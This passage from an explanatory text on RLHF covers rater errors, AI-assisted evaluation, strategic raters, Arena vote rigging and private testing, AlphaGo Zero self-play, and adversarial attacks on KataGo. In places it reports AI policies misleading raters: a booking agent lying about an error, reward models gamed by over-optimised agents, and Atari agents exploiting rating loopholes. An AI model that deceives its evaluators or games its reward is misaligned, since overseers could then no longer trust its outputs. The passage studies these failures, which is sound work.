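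Real user feedback can also be useful. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 replies from real chatbot conversations, using what users wrote next as the rating. The larger model scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch reward models that favor length and style, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models, though it did worse on some other tests. The feedback needed careful filtering because users often complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request. An AI judge found and corrected 572 such cases. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The study did not test whether a policy trained on these scores would manipulate people.

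Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Raters who chat with the policy themselves are less protected, since their messages give it information about them.

### What makes a rater easy to mislead

RLHF depends on answers being easier to judge than to write. This is often true of a joke or a short summary, but to check a claim about a long document, a reader has to find the relevant part. The passages in Wen and colleagues' study would each take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and raters had about three minutes.

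More time does not make up for missing knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each code review and still missed many bugs, partly because they did not know the software libraries involved.

Neither time nor expertise helps evaluators who have no access to the evidence. The simulated users in the booking task could not see the error message, so even an expert in their place would have had no immediate way to detect the lie.

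People can sometimes catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), many successful participants did this by questioning a language model until it contradicted itself. The paper warns that this method may fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently. Wen and colleagues' raters could no longer use contradictions as a clue when training made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

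### AI help for raters

One remedy is to give raters an AI assistant that looks for flaws. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters working alone found something to criticise in 54% of model-written answers, compared with 78% when they had AI critiques. The average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, so the increase does not mean that raters caught that many more wrong answers.

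McAleese and colleagues ran a stricter test by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the team had known errors to look for. Their critic model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors reviewing on their own. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

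How the help appears on screen matters too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested different kinds of help on 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
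| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding when its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Showing raters the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on the AI too much, while showing only search results and quotations did not. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. The team also used the same sentences to choose the confidence cut-off and to measure accuracy, so the gain from combining people and AI may be slightly smaller on new material.

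The main objection is that an assistant may miss the same errors as the rater or the policy. Suppose a rater misses 40% of wrong answers and the assistant misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 12% of wrong answers get past both. If the assistant misses only answers that the rater also misses, 30% get past both. Jain and colleagues' method worked because the AI and the raters made different errors. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, but the raters' majority was still right 71.3% of the time.

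OpenAI's critics had more in common with the people and models they were checking. The 2022 critic learned from the same group of raters that it later assisted. CriticGPT started from the same trained network as the ChatGPT models in the study and learned through RLHF, so its training could also reward sounding convincing. The inserted bugs limit this risk, because contractors who know where the error is can tell whether a critique has found it. They give less protection against errors that no contractor would think to insert. Debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, also aims to expose such errors, and a later section covers how self-play can train models to debate.

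## Raters who act strategically

The raters in the earlier sections tried to pick the better answer but made mistakes. Other raters may have a different aim, such as steering the finished model, getting through the task quickly or moving a company up a public ranking. Each rater is then a player in a game, and their choices depend on what they expect to gain.

A method of combining reports is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal. If the developer trains the model to write answers of the average length, the target is 220 words. But if the fifth rater claims to want 1,300 words, the average rises to 400, that rater's ideal.

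The median, or middle value, is 200 words whether the fifth rater says 400 or 1,300. That rater could lower it to 150 by claiming to want very short answers, but this would move the model further from the 400 words they actually want. With the median, no rater in the group can bring the result closer to their own preference by lying.

### What one rater can do

RLHF raters compare answers instead of naming an ideal one, but they can still choose as if they had different tastes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a simple model. Each answer has measurable features, each rater gives every feature a weight, and an answer's benefit to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, then trains a policy for the group. Welfare is the total benefit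 to all raters.

They show that two existing methods for diverse raters are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, aims for the highest total benefit. In their example, which the table puts in terms of detail and warmth, rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Benefit to rater 1 | Benefit to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
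| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest raters, the method picks A. But if rater 1 chooses as though warmth were as bad as detail is good, A appears to give rater 1 no benefit. A's apparent total benefit then falls to 0.5, so the method picks B, and rater 1's real benefit rises to 0.75. The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to benefit the worst-off rater, and it fails in a similar case because a rater who pretends to dislike A appears to be the worst off.

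A single strategic rater can eliminate nearly all the achievable welfare. Suppose nine raters each get a benefit of 1 from option A and nothing from option B, while a tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. If the tenth rater chooses as though B were worth 10, the method picks B, and the total benefit falls from 9 to 0.01.

This worst case depends on the developer taking each rater's estimated weights at face value. A score gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the tenth rater would choose answers like B every time. Honest raters with a gap of 1 would choose A only 73% of the time, and the method would treat this difference in consistency as a difference in need.

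Ordinary RLHF gives one rater less power, because it fits a single reward model to everyone's choices and each choice counts once. If one of 40 raters with equal workloads goes from choosing B 60% of the time to always choosing it, B's share of all choices rises by only 1 percentage point. That could still change the result when the options are nearly tied, and the effect would be larger on a topic that few other raters see.

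### The median remedy and its price

Full protection against misreporting can greatly reduce the raters' total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For example, five raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise gives a total of 4.95. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance can only mix rules of these kinds. Following one rater gives a total of about 1, roughly a fifth of what the compromise achieves.

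Their remedy, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, therefore allows a small gain from misreporting. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
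3. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. The best policy then increases every feature whose median weight is positive and reduces every feature whose median weight is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. A rater who wants more warmth already gives it a positive weight, and exaggerating that weight cannot turn a negative median positive. But real features are often linked. For example, it is hard to make an answer both more detailed and shorter. When features are linked, raters may again benefit from exaggerating.

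Because the developer only estimates the weights, a rater can still gain something by misreporting. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, this gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover the policies that training might produce.

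The price is lost welfare, even when everyone is honest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage again, the bound on this loss is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from errors in estimating the weights. Increasing the number of raters from 10 to 40 halves the first term. But each rater would have to supply 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of comparisons would be 64 times as large.

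The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as the group grows, as it does when tastes are spread symmetrically. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the average benefit of mentioning the grants is positive, but the median is negative however many raters take part. The median method gives no extra weight to strong needs, whether real or exaggerated, so it would leave the grants out.

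### Whether raters know enough to misreport

The fifth rater could hit exactly 400 words only by knowing everyone else's report and the formula for combining them. Contractors see neither the other raters' choices nor the details of training, and they may care little about how the finished model behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic rater could achieve but do not measure how many raters behave this way.

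Raters can exaggerate their preferences without knowing anything about reward models. Someone who thinks chatbots are too cautious can choose the bolder answer every time, even when it is worse. This seems more likely among volunteers with a cause, or users rating a product they rely on, than among contractors, who have more immediate reasons to misreport.

### Pay, quality checks and copied answers

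If a comparison pays $1, a rater who takes four minutes to judge it properly earns $15 an hour, while one who skims both answers and clicks after 30 seconds earns $120. A developer can check for skimming by comparing each rater's choices with other people's, but this also gives raters a reason to choose what they expect others to choose. A rater who prefers B but expects 70% of the others to choose A is more likely to pass by choosing A. Measured agreement then rises because raters are hiding their disagreements.

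Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) point out another shortcut in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*: crowd workers can use a language model to raise their output and income. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and the text how many had used one. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on another platform, Prolific, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*.

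| Date | Platform | Restrictions | Estimated use of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | None | 33–46% |
| 3 July 2023 | Prolific | None | 33–35% |
| 23 July 2023 | Prolific | None | 27.6% |
| 23 July 2023 | Prolific | Direct request not to use one, source text shown as an image | 15.9% |

The strictest test on Prolific identified 31 workers as having used ChatGPT, for example because they had pasted in parts of its web page, but only 11 of them said they had used it. The summaries the team classified as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones but were also more alike. This similarity is a problem for preference data, which is supposed to record how people differ.

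These figures are more than three years old and come from a writing task, so they don't show how often raters use models for preference labels in 2026. Choosing A or B takes less typing than writing a summary, so a rater has less work to save by using a model, although reading two long answers is still a chore. The choice also leaves no text for a detector to examine. Models and the tools for using them have improved a great deal since the figures were collected.

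Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that checking raters against one another can reward honest effort when they judge independently, but not when they can copy the same low-effort source. Two people who consult the same language model will often agree more than two people who read carefully, so a simple agreement check can favour those who copy.

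Their solution is for the developer to ask a language model the same questions and give raters credit only for agreement that its answers don't explain. For the questions on which the model chose A, the score is how often two raters agree on the same question, minus how often their choices match across two different questions from this set. Someone who copies the model says A every time, so the two rates are equal and the score is zero. Suppose people generally favour A on 60% of these questions and B on the rest, and a careful rater follows the general view 85% of the time. Two careful raters then agree on the same question 74.5% of the time but match across different questions only 51% of the time, so their score is 23.5 points.

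Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions for this method on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model. The conditions held for simple cheating, where a rater copies or guesses on some questions, as long as the developer's check used the same model as the rater. They usually failed for more complex strategies, such as forming an honest opinion and blending it with the model's answer. The method still compares raters with their peers, so a person with sincere but unusual taste would score poorly.

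### Votes on public leaderboards

Companies have a stronger motive to vote strategically than most individual raters, because a high rank on the Arena website, formerly Chatbot Arena, is valuable publicity. Arena hides the models' names while visitors vote, then ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. Some developers also train on these votes, as NVIDIA did, so false votes could distort the reward used in training as well as Arena's ranking.

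Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation on about 1.7 million past votes to avoid disturbing the live site. They found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Only about 1% of contests involve any particular model, but Chatbot Arena estimates all the scores together, so votes on other contests can also change that model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a model by one place, while rigged voting raised it by 15.

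The attack depends on working out which models wrote the anonymous answers, and a simulation cannot show whether the live site would have caught it. Min and colleagues warned the operator in September 2024. A second team altered an offline copy of the leaderboard with roughly a thousand votes, as reported in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people can vote. The second team then worked with the site's developers on further defences, which by the team's analysis make such attacks substantially more expensive.

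### Private testing

Even when votes are honest, a company can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The paper's objection is a version of the best-of-N problem, because the highest score reflects luck as well as quality.

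To show the role of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, and a gap of 17 points, equivalent to winning 52.4% of contests, is ordinary noise. But a company benefits from this noise if it can choose among its scores. With margins of this size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

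The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and it noted that new votes after release shrink this gain towards zero. It also said that any provider could test privately, and that larger companies submit more variants because they develop more models.

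New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences in how much each version of a model pleases voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operator argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want. If they favour models that sound confident or agree with them more than other users would, private testing selects for those traits.

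Meta tested a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator called the tested version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to the site separately. Willison was disappointed by the operator's first response to Singh and colleagues, which he thought skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the weaker scores.

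Access to the votes and prompts may help too. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a "preliminary" label for every model that had been through anonymous testing. The policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026 keeps this label and promises a public list of retired models. But it still lets companies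 test several variants and see the results privately, with no fixed limit on the number of variants. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of three at a time and the publication of every score.

Arena has also begun to correct for biases in some votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it adjusted for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one in the earlier conversation. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents based on both votes and behaviour, such as whether users download the resulting files. Arena also has a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, from evaluation services it sells to AI companies and other businesses.

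### When human and machine want the same thing

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the opposite case, a game in which the human and the robot share the same payoff. This game, now often called an assistance game, includes RLHF as a special case. Only the human knows what the payoff depends on, so the robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it by watching what the human does.

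Even here, the most literal expression of the human's preferences may not be the best move. In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Making two staples would give the human the most value in the first round, but the robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or 46.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot learns that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

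In this game, the rater gains when the machine interprets the rating correctly. The human who makes one of each gives up a little at first to be better understood, and both players benefit. The rater who asked for 1,300 words also departed from the literal truth, but gained only because the developer misunderstood.

Real raters break several assumptions of the game, which has one human who knows which outcomes are valuable and can predict how the robot will interpret each move. A reward model learns from many people who want different things. A rater may have no settled view of a greeting or may miss a bug in a program. Raters also seldom know how their choices will affect training, so they can't adjust those choices to be more informative.

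The assumption about raters' payoffs is the easiest one for developers to make more realistic. A contractor who earns a fixed amount per comparison gains nothing from a better model. Wen and colleagues gave their raters a reason to look for the truth by paying them more for correct verdicts, but this only works for questions whose answers someone already knows.

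## Reward from winning: the comparison with Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. The rules determine who has won, so the game needs no rater. A program that plays both sides can therefore generate its own rewards as fast as its computers can finish games.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its training had begun with the moves of human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left the human games out. They gave a new program, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1, where 1 means a certain win for the player whose turn it is. Training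 then repeats these steps:

1. Search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the record of every move on the path.
2. Move. For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. After that, it always plays the move with the most simulations.
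3. Score. At the end of the game, the program applies the rules to find the winner. It labels every position +1 if the player to move went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.
4. Refit. Training brings the network's value for each position closer to the label, and its move probabilities closer to the shares of simulations in the search.
5. Test. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it generates the next 25,000 games.

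During the search, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that the network favours and shifts towards moves that turn out well.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the second move leads to better positions, so it runs 1,100 simulations on that move, 400 on the first and 100 on the third. Refitting the network to these counts moves its probabilities towards 25%, 69% and 6%, so the next search starts from a better guess. In the finished program, search raised the Elo rating from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185.

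For each position, the training loss is (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the label and v is the network's value for the position. The sum runs over moves, where π is a move's share of simulations and p is the probability the network gives that move.

The labels record the result exactly, but they are only a rough measure of individual moves. One blunder can lose a game that a player had handled well for 150 moves, and all of that player's positions are then labelled −1. Over many games such errors average out. If players win from a certain kind of position 60% of the time, the labels average 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, which is the value that minimises the squared error. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes the rules of Go as a noiseless verifier, because the final board determines the result. AlphaGo Zero introduced a few false labels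 by resigning games that looked lost. To check for this, the team played a tenth of the games to the end, and it kept the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

| Training run | Self-play games | Match after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 40 days, larger network | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |

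The program overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after only 36 hours. DeepMind (2017) described it as "its own teacher".

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, counts a draw as 0 and updates one network continually, without the 55% test. In matches of 100 games, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though with 5,000 specialised processors generating the training games. Each game needed its own network. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

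### An opponent of equal strength

A beginner who plays only professionals loses every game. All of the beginner's positions are labelled −1, so the labels do not separate good moves from bad ones. A professional who plays only beginners has the same problem, with every position labelled +1. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side has a 99% chance of winning carries 0.08 bits on average.

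Self-play keeps games even because the same network plays both sides. When the network improves, its opponent improves too, and moves that used to win stop winning. A fixed reward model, by contrast, gives a response the same score however much the policy improves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new program against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Because a network with random parameters almost always lost to KataGo, they started with an early, weak version of it and switched to a stronger one whenever the new program's win rate passed a threshold.

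Even in games, a program's win rate against itself does not measure progress, because it is always 50%. AlphaGo Zero used a 400-game test to measure progress. A new network exactly as strong as the old one would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

The reasoning also depends on one side's gain being the other's loss. According to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), self-play in Go and chess should reach superhuman strength given enough computing power, but the paper shows that self-play can stall when one model sets problems for another to solve.

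### Karpathy's argument

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo with RLHF. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* describes the imagined procedure. People would compare about 100,000 pairs of board positions and say which they preferred. A reward model would learn to imitate them, and the program would learn to reach positions with high scores. Karpathy's case against this has three premises:

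1. A rating of a position is a proxy for the chance of winning from it, and the two can differ.
2. Optimisation finds positions that the reward model scores highly by mistake.
3. Nobody can game the result of a finished game.

Karpathy concludes that ratings would not have produced anything like AlphaGo, and he also applies the first two premises to language models. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy calls the reward model used for language models "just a vibe check" and adds that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the language model learns to game it.

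AlphaGo Zero also uses a proxy, since its search favours positions that its network values highly, and the network can be wrong. But the program plays each game to a result. If the search steers towards a position that the network overrates, the side that relied on the estimate tends to lose, and training on the resulting labels of −1 lowers the estimate. A reward model that developers fit once to 100,000 comparisons receives no such correction.

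Silver and colleagues also give some direct evidence that human judgement is an imperfect proxy in Go. They trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Choosing the move an expert would choose is therefore a different goal from winning. This supports Karpathy only indirectly, because the second network imitated moves rather than learning from ratings.

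### Ratings against scores in Atari games

Atari video games provide a closer test. Each game computes a score, which researchers can hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to measure how well it plays. Christiano and colleagues did this with seven games. Contractors made about 5,500 comparisons of short clips for each game. In separate runs, a program made the comparisons instead, always choosing the clip with more points.

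With these simulated labels, the agents compared as follows with agents trained on the score itself:

- In Beamrider and Pong, they matched or came close to the score-trained agents with only 3,300 labels.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, they came close in the end but learned more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a racing game, they had difficulty learning, because an untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance.

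Human ratings usually worked about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human ratings never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, training on human ratings worked better than training on the game score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from before it could overtake. Each of these results with human ratings comes from a single run.

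In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used nine games and gave their agents recordings of an expert player to start from. The table compares the scores of agents trained on 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips, with those of similar agents trained on the game score. The last column describes separate runs in which people supplied the comparisons.

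| Game | Trained on comparisons | Trained on game score | Human labels against simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | Worse |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | Similar |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Worse |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | Worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Similar |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | Similar |
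| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | Similar |

Agents trained on comparisons did better than agents trained on the game score in two of nine games, Pong and Private Eye. The contest was uneven because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the score-trained agents saw every point. Human error cannot explain the low scores in the "trained on comparisons" column, since a program chose those labels. One cause is that comparisons do not record how many points separate two clips. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the penalty for ending a game was small and staying down left more time to shoot.

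The human runs show how ratings can mislead. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could gain by sometimes dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down deaths, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Ordinary labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5–10%, made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge.

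Karpathy's first premise, that what people prefer to see can differ from what wins, is therefore correct. But Enduro shows that a proxy can be easier to learn from than the real objective when the real objective gives a beginner almost no reward.

For the second premise, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed, which is over-optimisation. When labels kept arriving during training, the team found no lasting exploitation, because the labeller could mark down a trick as soon as it became common. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in Pong. When all the labels came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played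 endless rallies.

Fresh ratings would probably help less in Go. Anyone can see that a Pong player has missed the ball, but even professionals find it hard to judge a position in the middle of a Go game. A program that plays better than its raters will reach positions that they misjudge, and asking them again will not correct the mistake. Developers could show raters only finished boards and ask them to count the territory. The ratings would then nearly always be right, but a program can count territory faster by applying the rules.

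### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

The result of a Go match can be gamed. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo 97% of the time but loses to amateurs, so a high win rate against KataGo doesn't show that a program is good at Go.

KataGo learned by self-play, like AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues' program, the adversary, used a similar method but played all its games against fixed copies of KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for play well above human level. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

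The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the game records. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

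The adversary won these games under the rules, so the wins were labelled correctly, but they did not show general skill at Go. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so their results form a cycle like those in the section on preference games. A win rate measures strength only against the opponents in the sample. The adversary was optimised against a fixed KataGo, much as a policy in RLHF is optimised against a frozen reward model, and in both cases optimisation can find the target's faults.

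An earlier adversary came closer to exploiting how the result is scored. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo used no search, by leading it to pass too early. The game then ended with a few of the adversary's stray stones still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the computer Go rules on which KataGo had trained gave it no points for that territory, so it lost. AlphaGo Zero also trained under those rules because human scoring methods are not well defined for games that stop early, although its matches used Chinese scoring. Even in Go, the computed reward can differ slightly from the result human players would agree on.

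Wang and colleagues fixed the passing fault with a simple rule, and the earlier adversary lost all 1,000 games against the fixed version. The ring attack was harder to stop. KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

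Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training on more examples of the ring, which later versions of KataGo had already done. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for attacks and a copy of KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design.

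| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the ring, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More examples, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
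| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. New attackers beat every defence, but the defences made attacking harder, and more search usually helped. Against the December 2023 version, the modified ring attack won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

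Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause. A program that meets only an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore certain positions, so its mistakes there go uncorrected. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo was far from such an equilibrium, even though it was superhuman in ordinary play. Training against more varied opponents may help. In a fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against a range of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone. People could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

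Karpathy's third premise therefore holds for the result of a single game, apart from quirks of scoring, but not for the skill that a win rate is supposed to measure. His conclusion about AlphaGo can still be right. Self-play made KataGo far stronger than any person in ordinary games, and its weaknesses lie in positions that people had apparently never exploited. Training on human ratings would probably not reach that level, because the raters would have to recognise play much better than their own.

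### Judging and producing

Karpathy concedes that RLHF is useful, mainly because judging is often easier than producing. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they could pick a good one from several attempts. If the quality of a model's poems follows a normal distribution and a rater can always find the best of four, the chosen poem will on average be about one standard deviation above the model's mean. Training can then raise that mean, and the rater can choose again. The improvement stops when the rater can no longer tell which poem is best.

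The Atari experiments show that learning from human preferences can take a policy past human performance. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues started their agents from recordings of an expert who averaged 641 points. The agents beat the expert in every version of the experiment, including the one in which contractors chose between clips. The contractors did not need to be able to drive well themselves to recognise good driving.

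How much easier judging is than doing depends on the task. A reader can judge a poem by reading it, but the value of a Go position depends on the best moves that follow, so judging the position well takes much of the skill needed to play it.

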